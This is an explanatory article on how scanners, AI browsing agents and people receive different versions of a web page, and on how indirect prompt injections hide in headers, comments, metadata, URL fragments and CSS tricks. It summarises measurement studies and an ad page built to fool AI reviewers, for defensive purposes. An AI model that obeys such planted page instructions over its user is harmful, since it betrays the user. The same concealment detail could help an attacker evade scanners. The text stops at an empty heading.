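# How web pages differ between security scanners, AI browsing agents and people

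## From page source to screen: the versions of one web page

A web page starts as a text file on a server. A web browser builds several other versions from it, ending with the picture that most people see on a screen. Security scanners, which check pages for fraud or malicious code, often examine the text file. AI browsing agents are language models that use a browser to read pages, click and fill in forms for a user. Depending on the product, they may receive any of the versions. The versions do not all have the same content, so one reader may get a sentence that another does not.

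### What a browser does with a page

This section follows the order of events in *Populating the page*, a guide on MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers. The browser requests a page from a server, which returns the page source, a file written in HTML, the markup language of the web. The source contains the page's words, the tags that mark headings, paragraphs and links, and the addresses of other files, such as pictures, style sheets and scripts. MDN's sample page has one image, but its source contains only the image's file name and alternative text, a short description that replaces the image when someone cannot see it.

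Next, the browser parses the markup. It cuts the text into tokens (start tags, end tags, attribute names, values) and assembles them into the document object model, or DOM, a tree in which each element hangs below the element that encloses it. Parsing starts with the first chunk of the file, usually about 14 kilobytes. The tree can already differ a little from the file, because browsers never reject a page for faulty markup. *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)*, Kosaka's guide to the workings of Chrome, gives the example of two tags closed in the wrong order. The browser repairs the nesting without reporting an error, and the DOM holds the repaired version.

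Web pages can also include scripts, which are programs that run in the browser. When the parser reaches an ordinary script tag, it pauses while the script runs, because the script may change the document that the parser is building. Scripts can add, rewrite or delete any part of the tree. Many continue to work after the page has appeared, for instance when a reader clicks something or a server responds to a later request. Once scripts start running, the DOM can contain different words from the source.

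The browser reads the page's style rules, which decide how elements look, into a second tree and combines it with the DOM to make a render tree. This is the first step at which content drops out. If a rule turns off an element's display, the element stays in the DOM but never enters the render tree or reaches the screen. If a rule instead makes an element invisible but keeps its place, the element enters the render tree as a blank space. Styles can also add text that isn't in the DOM. In one of Kosaka's examples, a rule puts a greeting before a paragraph, and the greeting appears in the layout and on the screen.

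Layout gives every box a size and a position that depend on the window, so a phone and a desktop computer get different layouts from the same source. Painting then turns the boxes into pixels. The order matters because one element can lie on top of another. If the page has overlapping layers, a last step called compositing stacks them correctly. The result is the rendered page, which can still change. A picture that arrives late can push the text below it down the page, and the browser then has to repeat layout and painting.

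The browser builds the accessibility tree alongside the DOM rather than as a last step and, according to MDN, updates the two at the same time. This simplified tree gives each element a role (such as heading, link or button), a name computed from its text or labels, and a state, such as ticked or expanded. Screen readers, which speak pages aloud for blind users, work from this tree and not from the pixels.

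### Where scanners stop

A static scanner stops at the first step, the page source. It may well parse the source into its own tree, but it runs no scripts and applies no styles. It treats both a headline and a paragraph that never reaches the screen as text in a file. It can inspect a script's code but not the text that the script will later fetch from elsewhere.

A text extractor also works from the source, but it parses the markup, discards the tags and keeps only the words between them. Alternative text and screen-reader labels are usually stored inside tags as attributes, so a simple extractor loses them. It also drops the comments that programmers leave in the file. More elaborate extractors deliberately keep alternative text, or try to guess which paragraphs belong to the main article. Two extractors can therefore produce different texts from the same source.

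A rendering scanner loads the page in a real browser and goes through every step. Once the browser has painted the page, it holds a DOM, an accessibility tree and the pixels on screen, and the scanner has to choose which of these to inspect and when. Saying that a scanner renders the page therefore leaves out what it inspects and at what moment. One rendering scanner may search the DOM for suspicious text, while another compares screenshots with the login pages of banks.

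### What browsing agents receive

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which browsing agents work: the agent observes the page, decides on an action, carries it out on the live page, and observes again. The observation is a snapshot of the page, in whatever representation the model receives at that step. It can be out of date by the time the agent acts, because a browser can repaint sixty times a second, while a model may need several seconds to choose its next click.

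Jiang and colleagues sort observations into structured text, screenshots and hybrids of the two. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detectors of attacks on web agents, divides them more finely into six kinds: screenshots, screenshots with numbered elements, the page's images with machine-written captions, a text version of the numbered elements, the accessibility tree, and raw HTML. This list omits plain extracted text, which is common in current products.

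Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* is one such product. It retrieves the text of a web address for the model Claude without giving Claude a browser to operate, and it does not support pages that build their content with scripts. It also caches results, so the text may be older than the live page. One tester's notes, *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, describe a long, script-built programming tutorial that came back as a title, a preview notice and a placeholder for a drop-down menu, with none of the instructions for Python, Java or the other languages. The notes rely on Claude's own account of what it received, which is weaker evidence than a saved copy of the text, but the result is consistent with the tool's documentation.

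"Raw HTML" can mean either the file the server sent or the DOM written back out as HTML after scripts have changed it. Sample code in Cloudflare's documentation for browser agents uses the second kind. It opens a page in a browser, gets the document's current HTML and returns it to the agent. Because it does this immediately after opening the page, the HTML would not include anything a script adds a second later. The research framework AgentLab also takes its DOM from a running browser.

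The clearest current example of the accessibility tree in use is Playwright MCP, which lets language models drive a browser through Microsoft's automation library Playwright. Playwright's *Snapshots* shows a to-do page as the model receives it, with a heading named "todos", a text box, a list of items each with a tick box, and a footer giving the number of items left. Every element except the lines of plain text has a short reference, which the model names to click or type. The main reasons Playwright gives for preferring this to pictures are lower cost, exact targets and speed. According to Playwright, charts, image-heavy layouts and applications that draw their own interface on a canvas need a screenshot as well. Its *Vision Mode* adds custom controls without labels for assistive technology to that list.

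Screenshot agents work from the pixels. In OpenAI's computer tool, the model receives a screenshot and returns actions, such as a click at a given pixel position. The developer's application performs them and sends back a new screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* does much the same for a whole desktop. These models get the layout, colours and pictures, but no alternative text unless the page displays it.

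The numbered screenshot, which researchers call Set-of-Marks, is a compromise in which software draws a numbered box around every clickable element and the model answers with a number instead of estimating a position. AgentLab can combine these marks with the accessibility tree. This type of observation is the most likely to appear in out-of-date descriptions, because the popular open-source framework Browser Use was long the standard example. Browser Use's *All Parameters*, which covers versions before 1.0, lists highlighting interactive elements for the model as on by default. Version 1.0 still draws orange brackets around the element in use, but they are for the person watching and never appear in the agent's screenshots.

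Many current products combine several of these versions. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives Claude separate commands for getting the accessibility tree, getting the page's visible text and taking a screenshot, and Claude chooses among them as it works. By default the tree covers only visible elements, but a wider setting adds those outside the window. The output is supposed to stop at 50,000 characters. However, the browser runs in the developer's own application and Anthropic's interface does not enforce these conventions, so two companies that deploy the same tool can feed the model somewhat different versions of the same page.

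In the newest designs, the agent uses code to choose what it reads. At each step, the agent in Browser Use 1.0 writes a short program, runs it against the browser and reads the output. OpenAI now recommends a similar arrangement for its GPT-6 Astra model. Such an agent may take a screenshot at one step and extract a single paragraph from the DOM at the next, so nobody can tell beforehand which version of the page it will read.

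### Indirect prompt injection

The main security worry when AI systems read web pages is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that an AI system reads, meaning them to override the user's request. It is "indirect" because the instructions arrive through the content and not through the conversation. Liu and colleagues write an agent's action at step t as aₜ = f(oₜ, pᵤ, pₛ, Hₜ), where f is the model, oₜ the observation, pᵤ the user's request, pₛ the developer's standing instructions and Hₜ the record of earlier actions, which some agents leave out. An attacker who can alter the page, either as the site's owner or as an ordinary user who posts a comment or a product listing, changes oₜ in the hope of changing aₜ. Page content that never gets into oₜ cannot work in this way. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content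 even when they conflict with the user's.

### One shop page, reader by reader

Suppose a small shop sells a teapot on a page with six items of interest.

- The price stands in ordinary text beside the product's name.
- A comment in the source reminds the shop's programmer to change the banner in spring.
- The returns policy is in the source, but a style rule keeps its display off until someone clicks the word "Returns".
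- A photo shows the teapot, with the alternative text "blue enamel teapot".
- A button bears a drawing of a basket and no words. Its tag carries the label "Add to basket" for screen readers.
- A stock notice, "3 left", is not in the source. A script asks the shop's server for the number and then adds the line.

The table applies when the whole page fits in the window, the stock notice has arrived, and nobody has opened the returns policy. The text extractor is a simple one that keeps no attributes.

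| Reader | Price | Source comment | Returns policy | Photo | Basket button | Stock notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static scanner | yes | yes | yes | alternative text | label | no |
| Text extractor | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Rendering scanner that inspects the DOM | yes | yes | yes | alternative text | label | yes |
| Rendering scanner that inspects a screenshot | yes | no | no | picture | drawing | yes |
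| Agent with text extracted from the source | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Agent with visible text from a live browser | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Agent with raw HTML from a live browser | yes | yes | yes | alternative text | label | yes |
| Agent with the accessibility tree | yes | no | no | alternative text | label | yes |
| Agent with a screenshot | yes | no | no | picture | drawing | yes |
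| Agent with a numbered screenshot | yes | no | no | picture | drawing and number | yes |
| Agent with accessibility tree and screenshot | yes | no | no | picture and alternative text | drawing and label | yes |
| Person looking at the screen | yes | no | no | picture | drawing | yes |
| Person using a screen reader | yes | no | no | alternative text | label | yes |

Only the price reaches every scanner, agent and person in the same form. A static scanner often checks pages for an agent that reads the accessibility tree. Of the two, only the scanner receives the programmer's comment and the returns policy, while the agent receives the stock notice, which the scanner cannot examine. A text extractor and a screenshot agent share only the price on this page.

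The DOM comes closest to holding everything, but it has gaps too. It contains only the address of the teapot's photo, so if the photo had "Sale ends Sunday" written across it, those words would appear on the screen but not in the DOM. The same would be true of a "New" that the style sheet added before the product's name.

What each scanner or agent sees depends largely on how the shop built its page. If the stock number were written directly into the source, the static scanner would see it. If a script fetched the returns policy only after a click, the static scanner would miss it. If the basket button had no label, an agent using the accessibility tree would find a button with no name, while the screenshot agent would be unaffected.

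The table also describes the page at only one moment. When the shopper clicks "Returns", the browser turns on the policy's display, recomputes the layout, repaints the page and updates the accessibility tree. The policy now reaches both people and every agent in the table. The static scanner and the text extractor still have what they had before, because the file on the server has not changed.

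## What counts as a gap between views, and what does not

On the teapot page, the static scanner had the returns policy from the start, but the shopper got it only after a click. Their content differed for a while, though the shop did not intend to hide anything. We need a stricter definition of a view than "what somebody sees" to decide whether this difference is a gap and whether it matters.

### Views as sets of content

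Part of the definition predates AI agents. Booth (2008), an HP engineer writing to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, suggested treating whatever lies behind a web address as a function, f: (Time × Request) → Representation. The same address can return different files at different times, or to different requests at the same time. A request carries details about the visitor, such as the browser's name, the preferred language and any login.

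Booth's function ends with the file that the server returns. Jiang and colleagues supply the next step with oₜ = O(sₜ), in which an agent's observation depends on the state of the page at step t, after scripts have run and somebody has perhaps clicked. Together the two give

view = R(s(w, t, v))

where w is the page, t the moment, v the visitor as the server identifies it, s the state the page has reached for that visitor, and R the representation that the reader works from, such as the page source, the accessibility tree or the pixels. The scanner, the agent and the person each have their own R, t and v.

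A scanner, an AI agent and a person each have a view of a page, which is the set of words, pictures and controls they could report. A gap exists when an item is in one view but missing from another. If one reader gets a price from the DOM and another gets the same price from pixels, there is no gap, because the words are the same.

The definition is based on content because programs often handle a file differently without changing the content a reader receives. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026), a study of PDF files, started with 532 groups of test files. Programs differed in some observable way in 154 of them, but the extracted text differed in only 72, and only those 72 could change the text that reaches a language model.

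P is the hardest set to measure, since no browser command returns what a person can read. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a detector of hidden instructions in documents, approximates P with text recognition. It renders the region of the page that a suspicious block of text occupies, then runs text recognition on the image. Any words in the block that the recognition software misses count as hidden, whatever the hiding method. Because the software could read almost-white letters on white that a person would miss, PhantomLint blurs low-contrast regions before running text recognition.

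P also has to be what a person could read, whether or not anyone does. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an instruction to AI systems in the footer of a scam betting site. Few visitors read footers, but the instruction was visible on the screen, so it belongs in P.

### Three gaps and three causes

Content in A but not in P reaches the agent without the person's knowledge. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes this effect in agents that read the DOM. The opposite gap, content in P but not in A, can leave an agent with an incomplete picture of the page. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes this weakness in agents that rely on the DOM alone.

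For security, the most important gap is content in A but not in S, because it reaches the agent unchecked. This content may be plainly visible to the person, as the stock notice was. Content in S but not in A is also a problem, because a scanner can raise an alarm over text that the agent will never receive.

Under the formula, two readers with the same R, t and v for the same page get the same view, so every gap comes from a difference in representation, time or visitor, or from some combination of these. When a site varies its pages at random, such as when a shop tests two designs, the design a visitor gets can count as part of that visitor's identity, because sites usually record it. The table gives a harmless example of each combination.

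| Gap | Different representation | Different time | Different visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads what the person cannot see | Raw HTML includes the folded returns policy | The agent still has "3 left" after the screen changes to "2 left" | The agent's browser asks for German and gets the German description |
| The person sees what the agent does not read | The photo has "Sale ends Sunday" written across it, and the agent reads the DOM | A discount banner loads after the agent's snapshot | The person has logged in and gets a member's price |
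| The agent reads what the scanner never examined | A script adds the stock notice, and the static scanner runs no scripts | The shop rewrites the description after the scan | The scanner connects from abroad and gets the export page |

A time gap can occur without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues show one on the home page of *Forbes* magazine. After the page finishes its first rendering, an agent chooses where to click, but an advertisement loads over part of that area before the agent clicks. The click lands on the advertisement and takes the agent to another site. A person would notice the change and wait, or close the advertisement.

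Visitor gaps are often just as ordinary. Logins and paywalls are meant to show different people different content, whereas cloaking does this to deceive. Google's spam policies for web search allow a paywall as long as Google's crawler can see the full content as a subscriber would.

The cause of a difference can be hard to identify from outside. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected pages containing instructions to AI systems and later reloaded those with instructions in ordinary page elements. In about a third of these cases, the instruction was gone. The site might have changed the page (time) or sent different content to the automated browser (visitor). Because either was possible, the researchers reopened pages in a normal browser window and checked them by hand.

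### Bugs, disguised spelling and instructions in plain sight

A gap can exist even when every program works as intended. A paragraph lost by a faulty browser is a bug that an update will fix, but the words in a photograph are missing from the DOM even when the browser works correctly. Jiang and colleagues make the same distinction: their attacker controls a website and its scripts but exploits no flaw in the browser or the operating system. The distinction is less clear where a specification leaves room for choice. The PDF study looked for such cases, in which two programs can plausibly interpret the same file differently. The difference counts as a gap if neither program is at fault.

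Disguised spelling does not count as a gap between views. Unit 42 describes attackers who replace a Latin letter with a Greek or Cyrillic one of the same shape, so that a filter searching for the usual spelling finds no match. The item was still in S, because the scanner received the text even though it failed to recognise it. It is better to make the scanner treat look-alike letters as equal than to give it a different view of the page.

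Invisible characters can create a gap between views, but they don't always. When they are scattered through a visible word, they break a filter's match, but scanners, agents and people all still receive the word, so there is no gap. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) also describes invisible characters that spell out an entire message. This is a gap, because an agent can receive the message but a person can't see it.

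Injected instructions don't require a gap between views. Visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%. Khodayari and colleagues found that a far smaller share was visible, but they searched for fixed phrases in a web archive and other scans, so the two figures are not directly comparable. When the scanner, the agent and the person can all see an instruction, better rendering doesn't help detect it, and the scanner has to detect it from its meaning. Some visible instructions to AI are harmless. For example, Unit 42 opens its article with a note asking AI agents to treat the article's examples as educational.

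A gap can also mislead a model when the text contains no instruction. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) examined ten programs that extract text from Office documents and found 31 channels through which the extracted content could differ from what a person sees. The extracted text also differed from the displayed page in reading order, displayed values and where words begin and end. Five attacks built on these differences misled all eight chat assistants and coding agents tested. None of the attacks contained an instruction, so a detector that looks only for commands would miss them.

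### Hard cases

Defining P in two ways removes much of the difficulty with ordinary pages. The first definition covers what a person can read at this moment. The second, the reachable view, also includes whatever would appear through normal use of the page, such as scrolling, clicking, pointing at something or printing.

Collapsed menus are part of the reachable view, though not the momentary one. The gap between a shopper and an agent reading raw HTML is real, but it lasts only until the shopper opens the menu. Designers use collapsible menus and tabs, slideshows and tooltips to keep crowded pages readable, and visitors know how to open them. Google's policies expressly allow all of these, along with text meant only for screen readers.

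Text below the first screen is a similar case, although it can be counted as hidden. Khodayari and colleagues counted 1,802 instructions as non-visible because they lay outside the browser window. By that rule, most of a long news article is hidden when the page opens, so their count may include text that anyone would reach by scrolling. Text that a style rule pushes far beyond the page's left edge is different, because scrolling cannot bring it into view. Khodayari and colleagues recorded such large offsets separately and found only 20. Google lists off-screen positioning among its examples of abuse.

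Print-only text takes more effort to reach. A page can have separate style rules for paper, which a publisher may use to print the full address beside each link or a line saying where the article came from. This text may be in the source and the DOM but not appear on screen. It is in the reachable view because anyone can open a print preview, though few people will. Google's policies don't mention print-only text, but their test of purpose seems to allow it. A program that saves a page through the browser's print function may capture this text and miss other text that the designer left out of the print version.

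The hardest case concerns the web address, not the page. The text after a # sign in an address, called the fragment, usually tells the browser which part of the page to jump to. The internet standard for addresses, in a passage quoted by Reschke (2011), leaves the fragment entirely to the browser, which separates it from the rest of the address before fetching anything, so the server never receives it.

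Simonovich (2025) reported in *HashJack* that three AI browser assistants passed the whole address, including the fragment, to their models. Someone could therefore put instructions in the fragment of a link to a legitimate website, and the assistant might follow them. The site's file stayed the same, its server logs showed the address without the fragment, and network filters had no fragment to inspect.

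This is a gap between what the page contains and what the model receives, so it is not a gap between views of a page under the definition above. The fragment is not an input to Booth's function because it is not part of the request. (Some sites have scripts that change the page based on the fragment, and those changes do belong to the page's state.) A scanner could examine every representation of the page and still miss the text in the fragment, but a check on the model's complete input could find it. The person might also notice it in the address bar.

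Microsoft and Perplexity fixed their assistants in October and November 2025, but Google marked the report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", and the issue was still open when Simonovich published on November 25. The technique failed against Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas.

### Hiddenness and intent

Hidden text alone does not show harmful intent. Google's rule depends on purpose and covers hidden text that a site includes "solely to manipulate search engines". The best evidence comes from GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. Nakibly and Babo scanned 142.7 million posts there and found that 4.9 million of them (3.4%) contained text that GitHub does not display. Only 2,281 posts held hidden text addressed to AI systems, and 43 of those were attacks, or about one for every 114,000 posts with hidden text. The ratio will differ on other sites, but most of the hidden text was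 material that any site might contain, such as notes to human editors, disabled passages, and markers for software.

Even a hidden instruction to an AI system can have a defensible purpose. Murray found an academic paper with a hidden instruction for AI reviewers to include a particular phrase, meant to catch referees who had used a chatbot to do their reviews. Other papers contained hidden requests for a favourable review. Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of instructions meant to protect personal data or copyright, or to expose bots.

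Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it is meant to make another party's agent act against that party. To apply this definition, an investigator has to find out who wrote the text, whose agent will read it and what it tells the agent to do. For example, a project that leaves a hidden note telling its own agent to skip a task is configuring its software, but it is an attack if an outsider tells that agent to skip a security check.

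Hidden text is easy to attribute to the wrong person. GitHub copies a project's template, including any hidden notes, into each new post. Such template text made up 60% of the items that Nakibly and Babo's classifiers had kept. Google warns that intruders sometimes add hidden text to other people's websites, so the owner may also be a victim.

Signs of preparation are stronger evidence of bad intent than hidden text is. Nine of the 43 attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the project's files. A request to send data to a working collection address is also stronger evidence than one to an address that can't receive anything, which suggests a test. A claim to be testing proves little, since any attacker can make it. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts on one page, hidden by several methods at once. A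 folding menu doesn't need several hiding methods, and readers can open it.

The wording of the hidden text is a poor guide without this context. A language model labelled 1,019 of the GitHub posts as attacks, and human reviewers confirmed 32 of them. The model had given the other 11 real attacks a milder label. It had little more than each post's title, its hidden text and the project's name, while the reviewers also opened the visible post, the project and, where it mattered, the code.

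## Text in the source that no person sees

Website owners hid text from people long before AI agents began to read pages. Early search engines ranked a page partly by how often it contained the words of a search. *Spam*, a section of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, gives the example of a page that repeats "maui golf real estate" many times to attract property buyers. The repetition irritated visitors, so some spammers gave the repeated words the same colour as the background. Visitors saw blank space, but the search engine's indexing program still read the words in the HTML and listed the page under them.

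*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) separates the tricks that raise a page's rank from the tricks that conceal them. Hiding text keeps visitors and the search company's editors from noticing the repeated words and long lists of links that raise the rank, but doesn't raise it further. Similarly, the wording of instructions to AI may influence the model, and hiding them keeps people from noticing. Besides text in the background colour, the paper lists links attached to transparent images one pixel wide and scripts that hide elements of the page.

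Most of these tricks are still in use. Google's spam policies for web search list white text on a white background, text behind an image, text positioned off screen, and text with a size or opacity of zero. Walsh (2026) reports in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that white-on-white text has now appeared in a US court filing.

Search engines came to rely less on text that only they could see. By 2005 they gave little or no weight to the keyword lists that site owners put in a page's metadata. They also began to rank pages by the links between them. Google says hidden text will not make one site outrank another, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Ignore Hidden Text On A Page*. An AI agent that has opened only one page often has nothing else to compare the hidden text with.

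### A search through 1.2 billion addresses

In April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues released the most detailed public count of instructions to AI on web pages. They took about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (server names such as www.example.org). They added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan computers connected to the internet.

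They then searched this material for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions and got 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, judging those with repeated wording and surroundings as groups. They accepted every match in a response header, reasoning that such phrases do not belong in a standard web protocol. This left 15,387 confirmed instructions on 11,722 pages. Of these, 12,075 came from Common Crawl, where they appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

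The true number is probably higher, because the search missed unusual wording, most languages other than English, words inside images, and instructions that a site sends only to AI agents. But the total includes copies, so it is a poor measure of how many people write such text. Khodayari and colleagues grouped near-identical wordings into 363 templates, 54 of which made up 95% of the instructions. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts, and one custom header field appeared on 1,017. If these are the same deployment, which seems likely because the counts are so close, about half of the 2,042 hosts in the data carry the same sentence in the same header.

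Most of the instructions were crude. The researchers labelled 8,894 of them as attempts to disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. Only 13 were attempts to extract secrets. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an instruction at that time.

### Carriers that browsers never display

About 70% of the instructions (10,779) were in parts of a server's reply that a browser never displays. The largest group, 7,887, was in response headers, which are lines of technical information that a server sends before the page, such as the file type and how long a browser may keep a copy. Site owners can add their own headers, and two custom header names account for 96% of the instructions found in headers.

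Headers are not part of the page source, the DOM or the rendered page, so text extractors and scanners that receive only the HTML miss them. The six kinds of observation in *WAInjectBench* don't include headers either. Most browsing agents would therefore never read the most common carrier in this data, though an agent could receive headers from a simpler tool that fetches an address and prints the server's whole reply.

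The share of instructions found in headers also depends on the data source. It was about 45% in the Common Crawl data and about 75% in the Censys and Shodan data, which come from scanning servers rather than following links.

Structured data, a block of labelled facts that a site includes for search engines, comes next with 1,996 instructions. On the teapot page, it might give the product's name, price and stock status in a fixed format. The block is in the source and the DOM but not on the screen. Whether it reaches an agent as text depends on the extractor. Site owners usually put structured data inside a script tag, which many extractors discard, but some tools look for it because it is easy to process.

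Comments held 675 instructions, about half in HTML comments and nearly all the rest in script comments. An agent receives HTML comments if it is given the raw HTML, but not if it is given extracted text.

Another 221 instructions were in page metadata, the descriptive fields at the top of an HTML file. Many were in the fields that social networks and messaging services use to build link previews, so other programs can show the text to people who never open the page. Eight were page titles, which browsers show on the tab, so the label "never displayed" is slightly too strong for this group.

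Attributes such as the teapot photo's alternative text can also contain instructions. Web developers use custom attributes to store data for scripts, and these don't appear on the screen either. Khodayari and colleagues found some instructions in attributes but didn't count them separately from the HTML elements that held them.

A scanner can detect all of these carriers without rendering the page. It only has to parse the server's reply and list the text outside the displayed body. Deciding what to do with that text is harder, because nearly every site has metadata and comments.

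### How style rules hide ordinary text

The other 4,608 instructions were in ordinary HTML elements, such as paragraphs and boxes. Browsers display text in these elements by default, and it is usually hidden with CSS, the language of style rules. Every family of hiding techniques below leaves the words in the source and the DOM, and a simple text extractor keeps them because it applies no styles. The families differ in what a browser returns when a program requests the page's visible text, and in which signal reveals the hiding.

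The last column gives the number of instructions that Khodayari and colleagues recorded under each heading. One instruction can appear under several.

| Family | Browser's visible-text command | On the screen | Signal | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not displayed | omits the text | nothing, or a blank space | display or visibility setting | 281 |
| Shrunk | usually keeps it | nothing, or a speck | font size of 1 pixel or less; box 1 pixel or less in width or height | 1,358 by font; 851 by box |
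| Clipped | keeps it | nothing, or a fragment | a clipping rule that leaves no visible area | 108 |
| Matched to the background | keeps it | plain colour | contrast ratio close to 1 | 2,397 with a ratio below 4.5 |
| Transparent | keeps it | blank space | opacity of zero | 20 |
| Moved off screen | keeps it | nothing, even after scrolling | position far outside the page | 20 |
| Covered | keeps it | whatever lies on top | another element at the same point, or a layer setting below zero | 1,860 by overlap; 29 by layer |

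Text that is **not displayed** is the easiest kind of hidden text to detect in a running browser, because the browser has already computed which elements not to paint. The setting may belong to an enclosing element, however, so a checker has to look at the whole chain of enclosing elements. On the teapot page, for example, the paragraph containing the returns policy could have normal settings but be inside a box that is not displayed. A static scanner also can't tell that text is hidden if the rule hiding it is in a separate style sheet that the scanner never fetches.

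**Shrinking** reduces the size of either the letters or their container. If the container has no height, the page also needs a rule that cuts off the overflow, or the words will spill out below it. **Clipping** leaves the container at full size but limits the area that the browser paints. Neither technique is suspicious in itself, since web designers have long used tiny, clipped boxes for labels meant only for screen readers, such as "Add to basket" on a button that shows only a picture.

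Text that **matches the background** takes more work to detect. Murray calls this the most common way to hide an instruction in a document and notes that many academic papers contained white text on white. A checker needs both the colour of the letters and the colour behind them, which may come from an enclosing box, a gradient or a photograph. It also needs to catch colours that are nearly identical. Cutts, in *SEO Mistakes*, described a gift shop that had filled a page with search phrases in a grey that was almost white.

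**Transparency** applies to an element and everything inside it. As with switched-off elements, text with ordinary settings can be invisible because of an enclosing box. Menus and pictures that fade in often start at zero opacity, so a checker that runs too early will flag them.

Text **moved off screen** keeps its size and colour but sits thousands of pixels to the left of the page or above it. A harmless example is the "Skip to content" link on many sites, which stays outside the window until a keyboard user reaches it.

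**Covered** text is in the right place and has a readable colour, but something else is painted over it. Murray gives the example of a picture in the same position as the words. A checker can find such text by querying the browser for the top element at a given point. That element may also be a cookie notice or an advertisement, which a person can close to read the text underneath.

Hidden instructions often combine several of these methods. The 2,703 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues judged non-visible account for 6,924 entries in the last column, an average of about 2.6 each. The most common combination was tiny, low-contrast text underneath another element.

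### How much of it is really out of sight

To find out what people could see, Khodayari and colleagues opened the pages in an automated version of Chrome in January 2026. They waited 30 seconds for each page to finish loading, looked for the instruction in the DOM and tested its element against the signals in the table. Of the 4,608 instructions in HTML elements, 58.6% were non-visible and 5.1% (236) were visible. About 34% were gone, and the remaining 2% or so were on pages that would not load. Of the instructions still there, 92% were non-visible.

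Two of the rules behind this figure are generous. The first concerns contrast. The contrast ratio between two colours is

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Identical colours give a ratio of 1, and black on white gives 21. The gift shop's pale grey on white comes to about 1.16, which few people would notice. Khodayari and colleagues counted everything below 4.5 as non-visible.

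The 4.5 minimum comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which set this contrast ratio for ordinary text so that people with weak eyesight can read comfortably. Mid-grey text on white with a ratio of 4.48 fails, though most people can read it easily. Many legitimate sites use such colours. *WCAG AA Colour Contrast Audit* examined the home pages of 240 heavily crawled domains and found that, on average, only 59.8% of colour pairs reached 4.5. Only one site in five passed completely, according to Common Crawl's *Measuring Web Accessibility from Crawl Archives* (2026). In a larger annual survey by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, the share of home pages with low-contrast text rose from 79.1% in 2025 to 83.9% in 2026, as Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* reports.

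The second is the rule that treats text outside the browser window as non-visible. It caught 1,802 instructions, fewer than the number with low contrast, but on far more sites. The rule applied on 131 of the 139 hosts that had any non-visible instruction in an HTML element, while no other rule applied on more than 54. On many of those 131 hosts, the text may count as hidden only because the reader has to scroll to see it.

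The rule also affects where Khodayari and colleagues found visible instructions. They reported that 69% were at the top left of the page and at most 1.3% in footers and sidebars, which they took to mean that the visible minority is concentrated near the top. A footer is usually below the first screen, so an instruction there could hardly ever count as visible under their rule. Unit 42, by contrast, classed the instruction in the betting site's footer as visible text.

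Despite these objections, the evidence that most copies of the instructions are hidden is strong. At least 1,358 instructions, half of the 2,703, had letters no more than one pixel high, too small for anyone to read. Even if all the other instructions in HTML elements had been readable, 79% of the full 15,387 would still have been out of sight, compared with the study's figure of 87%. But the tiny letters came from only 11 hosts, so there is much weaker evidence that most site owners who use HTML elements mean to hide their instructions.

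### Other counts

Unit 42 uses different categories, and its figures come from telemetry, the data that its company's security systems collect. Visible text was the largest group, at 37.8%, followed by instructions in attributes (19.8%) and text with its display suppressed (16.9%). Zero-sized text made up 6.5%, text matched to the background 4.9%, and text moved off screen 3.5%. The description of Unit 42's chart gives 18.6% for attributes, but the shares add up to 100% only with 19.8%. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of pages behind these percentages.

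Unit 42's category names can be misleading. It counted an instruction in one page's metadata as an attribute, because metadata fields store their text in attributes. Its group for suppressed display also seems to include instructions in HTML comments. It has no group for response headers, which supplied half of the instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' study. This alone would make the instructions in their data look more hidden than those in Unit 42's, and the rule about scrolling increases the difference.

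The page with 24 injection attempts is Unit 42's most elaborate case. It advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The hidden text was meant to make AI security systems that check advertisements before publication approve the page. Whoever built the page labelled the attempts in the code as numbered layers. The attempts used most of the methods in the table above, along with attributes, disguised spelling and text that a script assembles after the page loads.

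Repeating the request in so many ways makes sense if the attacker doesn't know which version of the page the checker reads, because only one copy has to get through. Unit 42 calls this the first reported real-world attempt to get past an AI ad reviewer, but it knows of no confirmed case of such an attempt working against a system in use.

Google's security researchers looked for a trend in prompt injection by scanning several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, and reported the results in April 2026. They searched for familiar phrases, used Gemini to judge the purpose of each match, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless discussions of prompt injection. The rest included pranks, requests for a fair summary, self-promotion, and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site had text meant to lure AI readers to a second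 page that never finishes loading.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32%. Google does not give the starting number, and a rise over three months could come from a few sites that copied one another. The malicious examples were simple and looked mostly like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, so Google's scan cannot show whether the same is true there.

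### Two fraudulent sites

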